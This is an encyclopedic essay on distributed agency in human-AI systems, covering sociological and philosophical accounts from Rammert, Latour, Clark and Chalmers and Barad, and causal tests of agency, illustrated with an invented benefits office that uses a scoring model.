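# Distributed agency in human-AI systems

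## What distributed agency means

Distributed agency is agency spread over several people, machines and organisations, so that none of them performs the whole action alone. The sociologist Werner Rammert, in *Where the action is* (2008), introduced the idea by asking who flies the tourists to Tenerife on a holiday flight. The pilot knows the destination, commands the aircraft and can answer for what happens to it. She also has a co-pilot, and some accidents have depended on what the crew and air traffic control told each other. The autopilot corrects height, speed and direction for most of the journey. The airline chose the route and departure time, and it needed about 200 paying passengers for the flight to take place.

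Writers on AI now apply the same idea to joint actions, which people, software and an institution produce together. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026) describes "human-AI centaurs", composite actors that are neither purely human nor purely machine. *Protecting and Promoting Human Agency in Education* (2026) says more cautiously that agency in such systems "may not be located solely within the human or the machine". How bold either statement is depends on how one defines agency.

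### The standard account

Agency, in the plainest sense, is the capacity to act. Most philosophers of action start from an account that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* entry traces to Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson. On this account, a being has agency if it can form intentions and act on them. Its intentions, along with the related beliefs and desires, cause its behaviour and also explain it by showing what the agent was after. An agent can also do things unintentionally by acting on an intention. Someone who turns on a light and so alerts a burglar has done both, although she only meant to turn on the light. The intention must also cause the behaviour in the right way. Davidson imagined a climber who intends to loosen his grip to get rid of the man hanging on his rope. The intention unnerves him so much that his grip loosens by itself, so he has not performed an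 action even though his intention caused the movement.

The flight fits the standard account badly, though not hopelessly. The pilot intends to fly the aircraft, but the airline planned for 200 people to be in Tenerife that afternoon, and philosophers disagree about whether an airline can have intentions. Nor does the pilot directly intend the small corrections that keep the plane on course. A defender of the standard account can treat these corrections like the alerting of the burglar: the pilot deliberately switched the autopilot on, so what follows from that is her doing. This sounds odder for the automatic landing system, which according to Rammert sometimes restricts the pilot from intervening. But people can't call back a ball they have thrown either, and the throw is still their action. The defence still cannot identify one agent whose intention covers the whole flight. It gives a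 list of separate actions by the pilot, the controller and the airline, and leaves open whether carrying the tourists to Tenerife is anything more than those actions.

### Rammert's three levels

Rammert avoids the difficulty by distinguishing, with Ingo Schulz-Schaeffer, three levels of agency instead of looking for a single line between agents and everything else. A person or a program can act at any of these levels.

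At the level of causality, agency means only behaviour that has effects. A cash machine and a bank clerk can both hand over the notes, with the same result. Contingency also requires that the person or device could have acted otherwise. A mechanical door closer fails this test, but a car's navigation system passes because it calculates possible routes, evaluates them against set criteria and selects one. *Artificial Intelligence and Social Action* (Schrape 2025) takes the navigation example from the two sociologists' later work. At the level of intentionality, goals and reasons explain and guide the behaviour, as when a person books a week in Tenerife to get some sun. Rammert concedes that a chess program cannot literally intend to win, but engineers can build it, and its opponents can read it, as if it did. He thinks the thing to study is when people actually use the vocabulary of belief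 and intention to control or interpret a system.

Most defenders of the standard account would object to this last step because they are realists about mental states. They hold that it is right to ascribe an intention only where the corresponding internal state exists, however well the ascription predicts behaviour. Schrape's objection is that three levels are too few. He distinguishes choosing among given options from generating new ones, and adds a level above intentionality for the ability to carry experience from one area of life into another.

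People do not always act on the top level either. Rammert, citing the sociologist Jean-Claude Kaufmann, says that only five per cent of human activities involve a reflected intention and that the rest are practical habit and routine. Whatever its basis, the figure is weak evidence against the standard account, which does not require conscious deliberation before every act. A driver who changes gear without thinking still does so on the way to somewhere she intends to go. The figure is more relevant to comparing people with machines, because a person acting out of routine may be working on the same level as a program, or on a lower one.

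Rammert uses these levels to argue that "the mixed ensemble" of people, machines and programs flies the tourists, and that the pilot, the airline and the autopilot are each only parts of it. He recommends the concept of distributed agency only for advanced technologies in established arrangements of this kind. For a rudder or a jet engine, he thinks the vocabulary of mechanics is sufficient and talk of agency adds nothing. He defends the ensemble chiefly as the right unit for research. A sociologist can have good reason to study the flight as a whole without believing that the whole is an agent, but Rammert moves rather freely between these two claims. His later book, *Distributed Agency & Digital Technology*, extends the approach to case studies of air traffic control, self-driving cars and video surveillance.

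### Causal, constitutive and attributive claims

Saying that an action belongs to the interaction and not to any one party can mean at least three things, and people who agree on one often disagree on the others.

The weak reading is the causal claim that many parties help bring the action about. The flight could not have happened without the controller's clearance, the autopilot and the fares. Rammert makes the same point about Descartes, whose most famous sentence needed printers and hundreds of philosophy teachers to reach the world. Hardly anyone denies this, and it fits the standard account, since an action can depend on many other things and still be one person's action. But causes have no natural stopping point. Rammert's list for the flight also includes the tourist office and the aviation industry, so someone has to decide which contributions matter.

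The strong reading is the constitutive claim that the interaction is part of the action itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar distinction for personal autonomy, where other people may be causally necessary for someone to become and remain autonomous, or her relationship with them may be part of her autonomy itself. *Automation, Co-Agency, and Distributed Responsibility* (Kropp and Renner, 2026) defends the strong reading for people and machines. Its example, a composite based on two research projects, is a boy with a washing compulsion who tries out a wristband that measures skin conductance and heart rate and gently signals when his stress rises. He then has to apply what he has learned in therapy. His family learn from the signals which situations are hard for him, and using the device partly shapes the aims of the treatment. It is doubtful that the example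 supports more than the causal claim, because two parties can alter each other's aims over months without their exchange being part of what either does. The fuller case for the constitutive claim draws on Edwin Hutchins's study of ship navigation and Bruno Latour's sociology of networks.

On the attributive claim, an agent is whatever others treat as one. *Deutung und Delegation* (Schulz-Schaeffer, 2008) begins with people who swear at their computers. About two thirds of the respondents in one survey knew colleagues who did so, and the BBC reported on an American who had shot his laptop. Schulz-Schaeffer argues that anyone who punishes a machine is treating it as the author of its behaviour, mostly without reflecting on it. Krummheuer's *Technical Agency in Practice* similarly holds that an artefact has no built-in agency and that people enact its agency in dealing with it. In law, a company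 can own property and sue in its own name because statutes treat it as a person, and *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) notes that states and even some animals and natural features have received legal personhood. But the claim requires someone to treat the thing as an agent. If that person is an agent only because others treat her as one, and they in turn depend on others, agency never begins. The claim therefore works better for laptops and companies than as a general theory of agency.

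### Tools and deputies

Two more familiar arrangements resemble distributed agency, but the standard account easily explains both. One is the use of a tool. A person who hammers in a nail performs the whole action herself. The hammer's contribution is fixed by its long shaft and heavy head, and, as Rammert observes, its user has no menu of options and no dialogue with it. Other devices differ from this by degrees. Kropp and Renner contrast a blood pressure monitor, which anyone can switch off, with a pacemaker, which intervenes by itself, and with a wristband that adjusts its own warnings to the readings it takes. *Cognition spaces* (2026) gives the more abstract criterion that the artificial part is merely an instrument of human agency when it is simple, the person controls it closely, and the two exchange little.

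The other arrangement is delegation, in which one party hands a task to another, who chooses some or all of the means. When a manager asks her assistant to arrange a trip, she performs one action, the asking, and he performs another, with his own intentions and for reasons he can give. People now hand tasks to software in a way that looks similar. Chai and Railton (2025) give the example, in *Agency in Humans and AI*, of a passenger in a driverless taxi who names the destination and leaves the rest to the car's software. But the resemblance is limited. *Acting with AI* (2026), a paper on liability law, applies the philosopher Michael Bratman's conditions for acting together. For instance, each participant must intend that they do the thing together and must plan on the other's contribution. The paper argues that current AI systems form no such intentions, so the user believes in a shared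 plan that only the user has.

Distributed agency requires that an action result from how the parts respond to one another, with no single part performing the whole action. The parts don't need a shared plan. The person who draws up an airline's timetable and the controller who clears the landing may never have heard of each other. Distributed agency can include both tool use and delegation, as when the airline delegates the flying to a pilot, who uses the rudder.

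### A benefits office

The parts are easier to see in an invented case that has fewer of them than the flight. A public office pays benefits on 1,000 files a month. A model gives each file a score between 0 and 1 based on how closely it resembles past cases of overpayment, and flags every file that scores above a threshold. A caseworker reads each flagged file and decides whether the payment continues or stops. The office pays the rest without further review. Its managers set the threshold and the time allowed per file. At a threshold of 0.7, the model flags 100 files, and the managers allow twelve minutes for each, or 20 hours in total.

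The model contributes optimisation. Its developers trained it towards an optimisation target, the quantity that a system is built or told to maximise. Here the target is the share of flagged files that contain an overpayment. A file with fluctuating earnings scores high because such files often contained errors in the past. The score carries no information about why the earnings fluctuate, except to the extent that the reason correlates with past errors. On Rammert's scale this is contingency, because the model's output could have been different and would have been for another file.

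The caseworker contributes deliberation. She can find a contract for seasonal work in the file, see that it explains the uneven earnings, and consider how stopping the payment would affect the claimant's rent. If asked why she let the payment continue, she can give the reason she acted on. The standard account describes her contribution better than it describes the others.

The managers' rules determine which files reach the caseworker and how long she has for each. Suppose they lower the threshold to 0.5, so that the model flags 300 files. She still has 20 hours, which now gives her four minutes per file, and she may no longer have time to read the contract. The model hasn't changed and nobody has told her to be less careful, yet she stops a payment she would have let through a month earlier.

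*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) provides terms for these positions. The caseworker is a gate, because no flagged file yields a decision without her. She would be a switch if payments on flagged files stopped by default and she could only step in to restore them. People commonly describe both arrangements as having a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve, or can stop, what a system proposes. The managers do neither for any particular file. They shape the decisions in advance and can revise the threshold after seeing the results. Baum and Laux call a gate "constitutive", meaning only that the output causally requires it. This is compatible with the weak reading of distributed agency but does not establish the strong one.

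In the case of the claimant whose payment stops, the causal claim is plainly true, because the threshold, the score and the four minutes all contributed to the decision. The attributive claim also has some support, since her letter names the office as the decision-maker and she will address her appeal to it. The constitutive claim is harder to settle. Much depends on whether the caseworker could have reached the same judgment if the file had not been flagged, or whether the uneven earnings looked suspicious to her only because the model had already singled them out.

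## Whether interaction forms part of the action or only causes it

The constitutive claim is that interaction is part of the action. Robert Rupert, a critic of a similar claim about thinking, describes that claim in *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition* (2004) as the view that a person's mental states literally include things in her surroundings, as wholes include their parts. If the constitutive claim is true, the model's score in the benefits office is part of stopping the payment, just as the caseworker's reading of the file is. An observer would see the same events if the score only caused her decision, so the constitutive claim needs an argument. Several of the best-known arguments are about thinking, and applying them to action takes a further step.

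### Composite actors

Bruno Latour helped to found actor-network theory, a sociological approach that treats events as the work of networks of people and things and describes both in the same terms. His *A Collective of Humans and Nonhumans* (1999) discusses two slogans from the American gun control debate. One says that guns kill people, so carrying a gun can turn a good citizen into a criminal. The National Rifle Association answers that people kill people, which makes the gun a neutral tool. Latour thinks both sides are wrong to treat the person and the gun as fixed. Suppose an angry man wants to injure someone but is too weak to do it alone, so he picks up a gun. Once he holds it, he may want to kill. Latour calls this change of goal "translation", and he ascribes the new goal to a composite of the two, "a citizen-gun, a gun-citizen". The gun also changes, from a sporting gun to a weapon.

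His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. When the man takes up the gun, a goal arises that neither of them had before.
2. The man and the gun have this goal only in combination.
3. An action belongs to whatever has the goal that the action carries out.
4. So the killing belongs to the combination.

Latour supports the first premise only with the story itself, though it is easy to believe of some people. The second premise is harder to accept. A defender of the standard account would say that the man noticed a new possibility, formed a new intention and acted on it, with the gun among the causes. Latour's example of the speed bump fits this description too. As the online course provider FutureLearn summarises it, the bump replaces the driver's aim of not endangering people with that of protecting the car's suspension, but both aims are the driver's. Latour can say that the gun has a goal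 because he counts what engineers call a function as a goal. In that sense the man and the gun both had goals all along, but it does not follow that they now share a wish to kill.

Latour also argues from the number of things an action needs. A chimpanzee needs a sharpened stick to get a banana, so he writes that the chimp plus the stick "reach" the banana, in the plural. Similarly, he treats flying as a property of the whole association of airports, planes and ticket counters, which is close to what Rammert says of the tourists' flight. But an action can need something without containing it, as a flight needs air. Gillett and colleagues (2022) describe the same problem for theories of the mind, which critics call cognitive bloat. If skin and skull no longer mark the limit, every relevant cause could count as part of the thinking. Latour sets no such limit and accepts that the number of actors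 varies. An overhead projector hardly counts as an actor while it works in a lecture, but when it breaks down it becomes many parts with repairers gathered around them.

The anthropologist Edwin Hutchins had better evidence, because he watched a group at work, the navigators of a US Navy ship he calls the Palau. In open water, one person usually navigates. Close to port, the calculations can be too much for one person, so a team of up to ten fixes the ship's position, usually every three minutes. Two sailors, one on each side of the ship, take the bearings of three landmarks and report them over an intercom. On the bridge, a recorder writes the bearings in a log and reads them aloud to a plotter, who draws them as lines on a chart. The lines cross at the ship's position. The plotter can find this position without having seen the landmarks, using bearings from sailors who don't need to know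 where the ship is.

In *Cognition in the Wild*, Hutchins concludes that the team is a computational system with cognitive properties that differ from those of its members. The reasoning is that something computes the position, and no member or instrument does so alone, so the team with its instruments must. This is a stronger case than the gun because taking a bearing is a step in the calculation, as adding up one column is a step in a long sum, and so in a clear sense it is part of the whole. Still, one can accept that the crew compute a position together without accepting that the crew has a mind. Button, in a sceptical review, objects that Hutchins's account of groups still rests on the traditional picture of the mind as a kind of computer. The case is also less useful for software than it looks, because the sailors all mean to help fix the ship's position, while the chart and the sighting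 device may be no more than their tools.

### Otto's notebook

In *The extended mind* (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers ask when something outside a person's body becomes part of her mind. One of their examples is Tetris, a computer game in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Turning a shape by 90 degrees in the head takes about 1,000 milliseconds, while choosing and pressing a button to turn it on the screen takes about 300. Players use the button partly to find out whether the shape fits, so turning it on the screen serves the same purpose as imagining it turned. Clark and Chalmers propose what philosophers now call the parity principle, that an outside process is part of a person's thinking if it would count as thinking had it happened in the head.

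Their main example concerns belief. Inga wants to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in a notebook that he carries everywhere, and walks there too. The argument has this form:

1. What makes something a belief is the role it plays in guiding what a person does.
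2. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it.
3. The address in the notebook plays the same role for Otto as the address in memory plays for Inga.
4. So Otto believed it before he opened the notebook, and the notebook entry is part of his belief.

The standard account explains actions partly by beliefs, so if Otto's belief is partly in the notebook, some of what makes his walk an action is there too. But the walk is still Otto's, and Clark and Chalmers conclude that Otto himself extends beyond his body, which makes him one larger agent rather than spreading the action over several. Opponents can also apply the principle in reverse and argue that if looking something up in a notebook is not remembering, the same process inside the head would not be remembering either. Choosing between the two versions seems to require a view on whether minds can extend, which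 is the question in dispute.

Clark and Chalmers count a notebook as part of a person's mind only under certain conditions. Otto consults his whenever it is relevant, can easily access its information, and accepts that information automatically. He also endorsed each entry when he wrote it, although Clark and Chalmers are unsure whether a belief requires this. Other people can serve the same purpose, such as a waiter who remembers a customer's favourite meals. They expected the internet of 1998 to fail several of these conditions for most users.

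A chatbot meets some of these conditions better than others. A regular user always has it available, but it composes new sentences that she has never endorsed. In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, the philosophers Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa quote Clark's later version of the automatic acceptance condition, on which a person should not usually subject the information to critical scrutiny. Oddly, this would make the chatbot part of a user's mind if she believed whatever it produced, but not if she checked every answer.

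Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024), in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, coin the term "midtended" for a process between creation steered from within and the extension of the mind into outside things. Noller (2025), in *4E cognition and the coevolution of human–AI interaction*, argues that language models help constitute human agency because they take part in human reasoning through dialogue and redirect it by filtering, ranking and generating content. The causal reading can explain much of this as influence, because a friend's remark can also change what someone decides to write next.

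*Enacting Media* describes a "second wave" of the extended-mind view, on which outside things matter because they complement the brain instead of matching it. This version suits AI better, because the model in the benefits office draws on far more past cases than a caseworker could remember. But it gives up the premise that the notebook and Inga's memory play the same role, so its supporters need another reason to call the model's work part of the caseworker's thinking. They usually point to how closely the person and the tool are connected.

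### Parties that take shape in the interaction

Latour's story and Otto's both start with a person and a thing and then join them. Karen Barad, a physicist by training, denies that the parties are determinate beforehand. In the interview *Intra-actions*, Barad explains that "intra-action" replaces "interaction", which implies that separate individuals exist first and then meet. On this view, individuals exist, but they get their boundaries and properties only within particular relations. Barad says agency "is an enactment, not something someone has". Speed and Disley, in a chapter on data-driven systems, summarize the idea as "relations come before relata", where relata are the things related.

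Barad draws on the physicist Niels Bohr, who held that it is meaningless to ascribe a definite position to a particle apart from an arrangement for measuring it. Barad's argument assumes that things have definite boundaries and properties only within some such arrangement, and that this is also true of people and machines. If both assumptions are true, there is no party before the interaction that the agency could belong to. This also undermines the causal claim, which treats the person and the machine as separate causes.

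The argument depends mostly on its premise about people and machines, which Bohr's physics does not establish. The caseworker had her training and habits before she opened the file. Barad could plausibly answer that earlier intra-actions formed her, but then she comes to today's file determinate enough to be a cause of what happens to it. The smaller claim that some features of the parties exist only within the arrangement is easier to defend. For example, no file is "flagged" until there is a threshold, and the office would have no reviewer without flagged files.

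The anthropologist Lucy Suchman came to a related view at Xerox in the 1980s, where she recorded pairs of people trying to operate a photocopier with the help of a computer program. The program could register only a few of their actions, such as pressing a button, and it responded according to the plan it had assigned to them. Users who had made a mistake sometimes took the next instruction as a sign that they had done the right thing. Suchman concluded that people work out what an instruction means as they try to follow it. In a 2007 book, she argued that such encounters also help to set the boundary between person and machine. Unlike Latour, she insisted that people and machines do not shape each other in the same way.

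### Coupling without parthood

Adams and Aizawa object that one thing is not part of another just because the two are reliably connected. They call the mistake of assuming otherwise the coupling-constitution fallacy, and illustrate it with a joke in which a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because, on Clark's view, "it was coupled to the mathematician". For example, the nerves leading to a muscle make it contract, but they are not part of the muscle, and their release of chemical signals is not part of the contraction.

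Much of the reasoning above is open to this objection. Latour's chimpanzee needs the stick, and need is a kind of coupling. Kirchhoff, in *Material Agency*, finds a "coupling as constitution argument" behind even the more moderate theories of how things can have agency. These theories hold that a proper explanation of what a person does with a technology must include how the technology transforms what they do. That seems right, but something can belong in the explanation of an action without being part of the action. The objection applies less to the Otto argument, which rests on the role of the notebook entry, and hardly at all to the navigators, whose bearings are steps in the calculation.

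Adams and Aizawa propose that thinking must involve "non-derived" content. A stop sign means stop because people agreed that it should, whereas a thought about a tree is about the tree without anyone's agreement. They also make the empirical claim that brains process information differently from devices such as phones and personal computers, and that this is why brains can handle language, recognise faces in varied conditions and drive cars while the devices cannot. Software now does all three, so these abilities are no longer evidence that it works differently from a brain, although it may.

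Their proposal is about thinking, but an action can have parts that do not think. When someone waves, the movement of her arm is part of the waving. A defender of the constitutive claim can therefore grant that the model in the benefits office understands nothing and still hold that its scoring is part of stopping a payment, though she has to explain what makes the scoring a part.

### Power and understanding

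Kirchhoff also objects to Latour's symmetry, which holds that a person and a technology that play matching roles do not differ in principle. He discusses a blind man finding his way with a cane. The cane extends the man's awareness into the street, but it can do so only for someone with a living body that moves and feels. The man and the cane depend on each other, but only the man understands where he is going.

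Latour could reply that symmetry is only his starting point, since he writes that full-fledged human subjects may be his "point of arrival". Adopting symmetry as a rule for research is harmless, but choosing to describe people and guns in the same terms does not show that they are alike.

Symmetry can also hide power. Otto writes his own notebook, whereas a company builds and updates a chatbot and may profit from the way people use it. Noller reports several critics who make this point. Jan Slaby uses the term "mind invasion" for social and technical systems that shape people's feelings and habits, often against their earlier leanings, and Haraldsen argues that many digital systems serve corporate interests that conflict with those of their users. Autonomy's *The ethics of extension* warns that technology companies already turn people's memories and habits into data for profit. Harris and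 Ashcraft (2019) make a similar charge against Barad's followers in *Doing Power, Deferring Difference*, arguing that organisation scholars tend to gloss over the queer and feminist side of Barad's work and so replicate existing inequities.

These are good reasons to be careful with the word "together". Even if the managers, the model and the caseworker stop a payment together, the managers can change the threshold and the caseworker cannot. But this inequality does not prevent each of them from being part of the action, so the criticism does not refute the constitutive claim. The criticism may even matter more if the claim is true. Clark and Chalmers suggest that interfering with a person's surroundings could in some cases be as morally serious as interfering with the person. A company would be interfering in this way if it altered a chatbot that someone relied on as Otto relies on his notebook.

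### Mutual manipulability

The philosopher of science Carl Craver devised a test for telling the parts of a biological mechanism from things that merely affect it. In 2012 David Kaplan proposed using the test on minds, partly because it does not require anyone to agree first on what thinking is. Krickel, in *Extended Cognition, The New Mechanists’ Mutual Manipulability Criterion*, sets it out for a system S with an activity ψ and a component X with an activity φ. The component's activity helps to constitute the system's activity if and only if two conditions hold:

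1. X's φ-ing is part of S's ψ-ing, in the sense that it takes place within the same region of space and time.
2. Some intervention on X's φ-ing would change S's ψ-ing, and some intervention on S's ψ-ing would change X's φ-ing.

Craver's example is a mouse searching for a hidden platform in a pool of cloudy water while its hippocampus, a region of the brain, maps the pool. Interfering with the mapping changes how the mouse swims, and changing what the mouse has to do changes the mapping. Gravity fails the test because it affects the mouse but stays the same whatever the mouse does. Kaplan applied the test to an experiment in which people copied a pattern of coloured blocks. They kept glancing back at the original instead of memorising it. Setting the task changed their eye movements, and copying took much longer when the experimenters made them fix their gaze on one spot. Kaplan concluded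 that the eye movements are part of the remembering.

Krickel criticises Kaplan for dropping the requirement that φ take place within ψ. Tiredness makes people sleep, and sleep makes them less tired, yet neither is part of the other. Without the requirement, the test would repeat the coupling-constitution fallacy. Michael Baumgartner and Wendy Wilutzky object that, with the requirement, one must know what the whole includes before applying the test. Krickel answers that lying within the whole only makes something a candidate, and that ruling it out in advance would beg the question just as much. The answer is fair, but it leaves the choice of the whole to whoever runs the test.

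The second condition also has a technical problem. An intervention on a whole activity directly changes some of its parts, just as changing a tune means changing some of its notes, so it is unclear whether the whole affected the part or the intervention affected both. To solve this, Krickel divides the activity into phases. Something counts as a component if an earlier phase causes what it does and a later phase results from it. For example, looking at the pattern leads to an eye movement, which leads to placing a block. Krickel still holds that a constituent cannot cause the thing it constitutes. *From mutual manipulation to cognitive extension* rejects this separation of causes from constituents and argues that when things continuously affect each other, their causal influence can itself make them parts of one system.

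For theories of mind, the test also lets in too much. The arm movements of people copying blocks pass the test, but nobody thinks this extends the mind in any interesting way. Krickel therefore adds a condition to pick out the components that belong to the thinking. For a theory of action, counting the arm movements seems right. However, a hammer also passes, because a heavier hammer drives the nail faster and a harder swing moves the hammer faster. The hammer is then part of the hammering, although the person performs the whole action. So something can be part of an action without being one of its agents.

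### A spell-checker and a coding agent

Whether something passes Krickel's version of the test can depend on how the activity is described, and the test doesn't determine which description to use. For example, a tenant writes to her landlord about the colour of the paint, with a spell-checker running. If someone switches its dictionary from British to American English, it underlines "colour" and she changes the word. If she moves on to the plumbing, it underlines other words. Typing a word leads to the underlining, which leads to a correction, so the spell-checker passes if the activity is producing a correctly spelled letter. If the activity is complaining about the paint, the spell-checker fails, because she makes the same complaint with either spelling.

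A coding agent is a program that writes, runs and corrects software on a user's instructions. Suppose a pharmacist uses one to build a tool that sorts her customers' emails. She asks for the angriest messages first. The first version places a long complaint about packaging above a polite note from someone whose medicine has not arrived. Seeing this, she realises that she cares about urgency, and she asks for a new ordering. The agent rewrites the code and adds a category for late deliveries, which she keeps and builds on. She might never have revised her aim if the first version had been different, and the agent's code depended on her instructions. They continue to influence each other in this way over forty exchanges. The agent's work passes the test even when the description of the activity includes her aim, whereas the spell-checker made no difference to what the tenant wanted to say.

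Even so, this shows only that the agent's work is part of the afternoon's programming, not that it is part of what the pharmacist does. Two chess players also affect each other's play, and the moves of both are part of the game, but Black's moves are not part of White's. Interventions alone cannot show whether the coding agent is more like a hammer, an opponent or a fellow navigator, because each of these passes the test as part of some whole. The test also gives only a yes or no answer, so it does not measure how much a part contributes.

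In the benefits office, whether the model's scoring is a part or only a cause depends on whether the whole is the caseworker's judgment or the office's handling of the file. The model scores a file before the caseworker opens it. A different score could change her judgment, but changing her judgment would not change that file's score. Even if the developers later retrained the model on her decisions, that would affect other files. The scoring is therefore a cause of her judgment and not part of it, even if the uneven earnings looked suspicious to her only because the model had flagged the file. The office's handling runs from the file's arrival to the letter that the claimant receives. The arrival leads to the scoring, which leads to the review, so by Krickel's version the scoring is part of what the office does. This supports distributed agency only if the handling is a single action, and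 it is not obvious that anything larger than the caseworker could be performing it.

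## Deciding which unit counts as the agent

An office can perform an action only if it is an agent. In the benefits office, the caseworker is the most obvious agent, but other candidates are the caseworker together with the model, and the whole office with its managers and rules. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that we can determine whether something is an agent only relative to a reference frame. They define agency as a system's capacity to steer outcomes toward a goal, which is broader than the standard account because it does not require intentions.

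### The four commitments of a frame

On the definition they adopt, an agent is distinct from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adjusts its behaviour in pursuit of that goal. Abel and colleagues argue that an observer can check each condition only after making a commitment of her own. The four commitments make up the frame:

1. A boundary between the agent and its surroundings. Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which may count as part of her or as part of the world, depending on what she is doing with it.
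2. A way to identify the source of an action, such as a list of causal variables. A bird is the source of its flapping, but a wall that a wrecking ball knocks over is not the source of its fall.
3. A principle for what counts as pursuing a goal. Without one, an observer could say that a broken thermostat stuck at 20 degrees has the goal of 20 degrees, or that a rock aims to convince everyone that it is a rock.
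4. A standard for adaptation. A program that always gives the same answer to the same input is adaptive if any change in its output counts, but not if its rule has to change.

The boundary is the least controversial of these, since people who draw different boundaries may be asking about different things. Abel and colleagues anticipate this reply and say that their argument depends on all four. For goals, they cite a result about inferring a system's reward from its behaviour. A reward of zero for everything fits any behaviour, because no action is better than another, so an observer needs some further principle, such as a preference for simple explanations.

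This shows that behaviour alone does not reveal a goal, but evidence can fit several answers even when only one is true. Abel and colleagues note that the problem arises when nobody intervenes on the system. They also call the choice of frame arbitrary, which goes further than their argument. Whether a building is tall depends on what it is compared with, but a pilot has good reason to compare it with her altitude. Abel and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal definition of a frame, no proof of their claim, and no answer to which principles for choosing a frame are defensible.

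### Three boundaries in the benefits office

In the month when the managers lower the threshold, the caseworker has less time per file and stops a payment that she would have let through before.

If the boundary is drawn around the caseworker, the score and the time limit are part of her surroundings. She is the source of the decision if the observer considers only the file's contents and her verdict. If the observer also considers the minutes she has per file, the change in her verdicts traces back to the managers, and she is a little less the source. Her goal may be to pay people what they are due or to clear the pile in 20 hours, and her behaviour in a rushed month fits both. If she now stops every payment with uneven earnings, she adapts only in the weak sense that different files get different verdicts.

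If the boundary includes the model, the unit receives all 1,000 files and does the flagging itself. The pair's goal is harder to identify, because the developers trained the model to find overpayments, whereas the caseworker also thinks about the claimant's rent. An observer who takes finding overpayments as the pair's goal would have to treat the caseworker's concern about the rent as a fault in the system.

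The third boundary includes the managers, so the new threshold comes from inside it. The office is then the source of the stricter treatment, and it adapts whenever the managers revise the threshold, even if the model stays the same. Depending on the boundary, the stopped payment is a caseworker's response to pressure or the result of the office's own policy, and both descriptions can be true. A claimant who knew only the first description might appeal against a careless reading of her file and never question the threshold.

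### A causal test

Intervening on a system can narrow down what its goals are. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) define agents as systems that would change their policy, or rule for choosing actions, if their actions affected the world differently. A profit-maximising firm would change its price if it learned that its customers had become more price-sensitive, whereas a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

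Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares that can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise on the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse chooses right, it finds the cheese with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.7, and if it chooses left, with probability 0.3. Changing q to 0.1 swaps these numbers, so a mouse that is aware of the change will go left. The mouse has to be able to learn of the change, for instance over many trials, so moving the cheese once without warning would not test whether it adapts.

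Further interventions show that the mouse cares about its position only as a means of getting the cheese, because it stops adjusting to the slipperiness of the ice when its position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese. Kenton and colleagues turn this kind of test into an algorithm that labels variables as decisions, goals or neither, and then groups decisions and goals into agents. They prove that the algorithm is correct under certain assumptions, including that agents always choose optimally. Tired people don't always choose optimally, so a caseworker who fails to adapt may still have a goal and have simply made a mistake.

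To apply the test to the benefits office, suppose a new law increases the time it takes claimants to get a wrongly stopped payment back from at most a day to three months, and everyone in the office knows this. The caseworker will probably want stronger evidence before she stops a payment, and so pass the test. If she has only four minutes and a rule of thumb, she may carry on as before and fail. This fits what Kenton and colleagues say, that people can be almost perfectly agentic in some contexts and manipulable like tools in others.

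The scoring model alone fails the test because its scores stay the same. Kenton and colleagues make the same point about a thermostat whose heater someone has altered so that it cools the room. The thermostat doesn't adapt, but its designers would have built it differently had they known about the change, so the thermostat and its design process together are an agent. By this reasoning, the scoring model passes when combined with developers who would retrain it. A chatbot may pass on its own, since it can change its advice without retraining when a user tells it about the three-month delay.

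The caseworker and the model pass the test as a pair if she adapts, but the caseworker and a stapler would pass for the same reason. If the score and her verdict are separate variables, the test identifies her as an agent and the score as information she uses. If there is only one variable for the outcome, the test treats the pair as a single agent. The whole office also passes, because its managers would raise the threshold or allow more time per file.

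All three units can therefore pass the test, so it does not settle which one is the agent. Kenton and colleagues accept that their results depend on which variables the modeller includes. If the caseworker cares about the claimant's rent but the modeller leaves it out, the payment itself will look like her goal. The choice of model can matter for safety. In a common design for learning systems, an "actor" picks actions using reward predictions from a "critic". Kenton and colleagues find two agents in a detailed model of this design and one in a coarser model, and both descriptions are accurate. But a diagram that includes the actor's choices without treating the actor as an agent wrongly suggests that the system is not trying to influence its reward.

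Another difficulty is that the algorithm counts a person and a robot as one agent when they pursue exactly the same goal. Kenton and colleagues call this an error and hope to correct it. They know it is an error only because they already believe that the person and the robot are two agents, so the test relies on a prior view about what counts as one agent. The algorithm would also merge the caseworker with her managers if they all cared only about correct payments, and separate them if she cared about rent and they cared about costs.

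The test also ties agency closely to consequences. A caseworker who refuses on principle to stop any payment without hearing from the claimant would still refuse if the effects were different. She therefore fails the test for that decision, even though she is acting for a reason she can state. On the standard account, her refusal is an action.

### Agency as a social licence

In *Discovering Agents*, once the variables are fixed, experiments on the system determine whether it is an agent. Timaite and Castelle disagree with this approach in *Agents without Agency* (2025). They defend a version of the attributive claim in which the status of agent depends on someone being answerable for what happens. They cite the anthropologist Laura Ahearn, who wrote in 2001 that agency is not a measurable quantity, and so they reject talk of AI systems with "increasing agency".

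Their scheme comes from the anthropologists N. J. Enfield and Paul Kockelman, who divide agency into flexibility and accountability. A flexible agent controls its behaviour, designs it to achieve something, and anticipates how others will react. An accountable agent can receive praise or blame, and has rights and duties to act in certain ways and to give reasons. Timaite and Castelle applied this scheme to six definitions of an agent in AI research from 1993 to 1997. All six included control and design. Only the definition by Cristiano Castelfranchi, who worked on multi-agent systems, included anticipation or any form of accountability. Its form of accountability was an expectation that agents return favours. A well-known textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig defined an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors.

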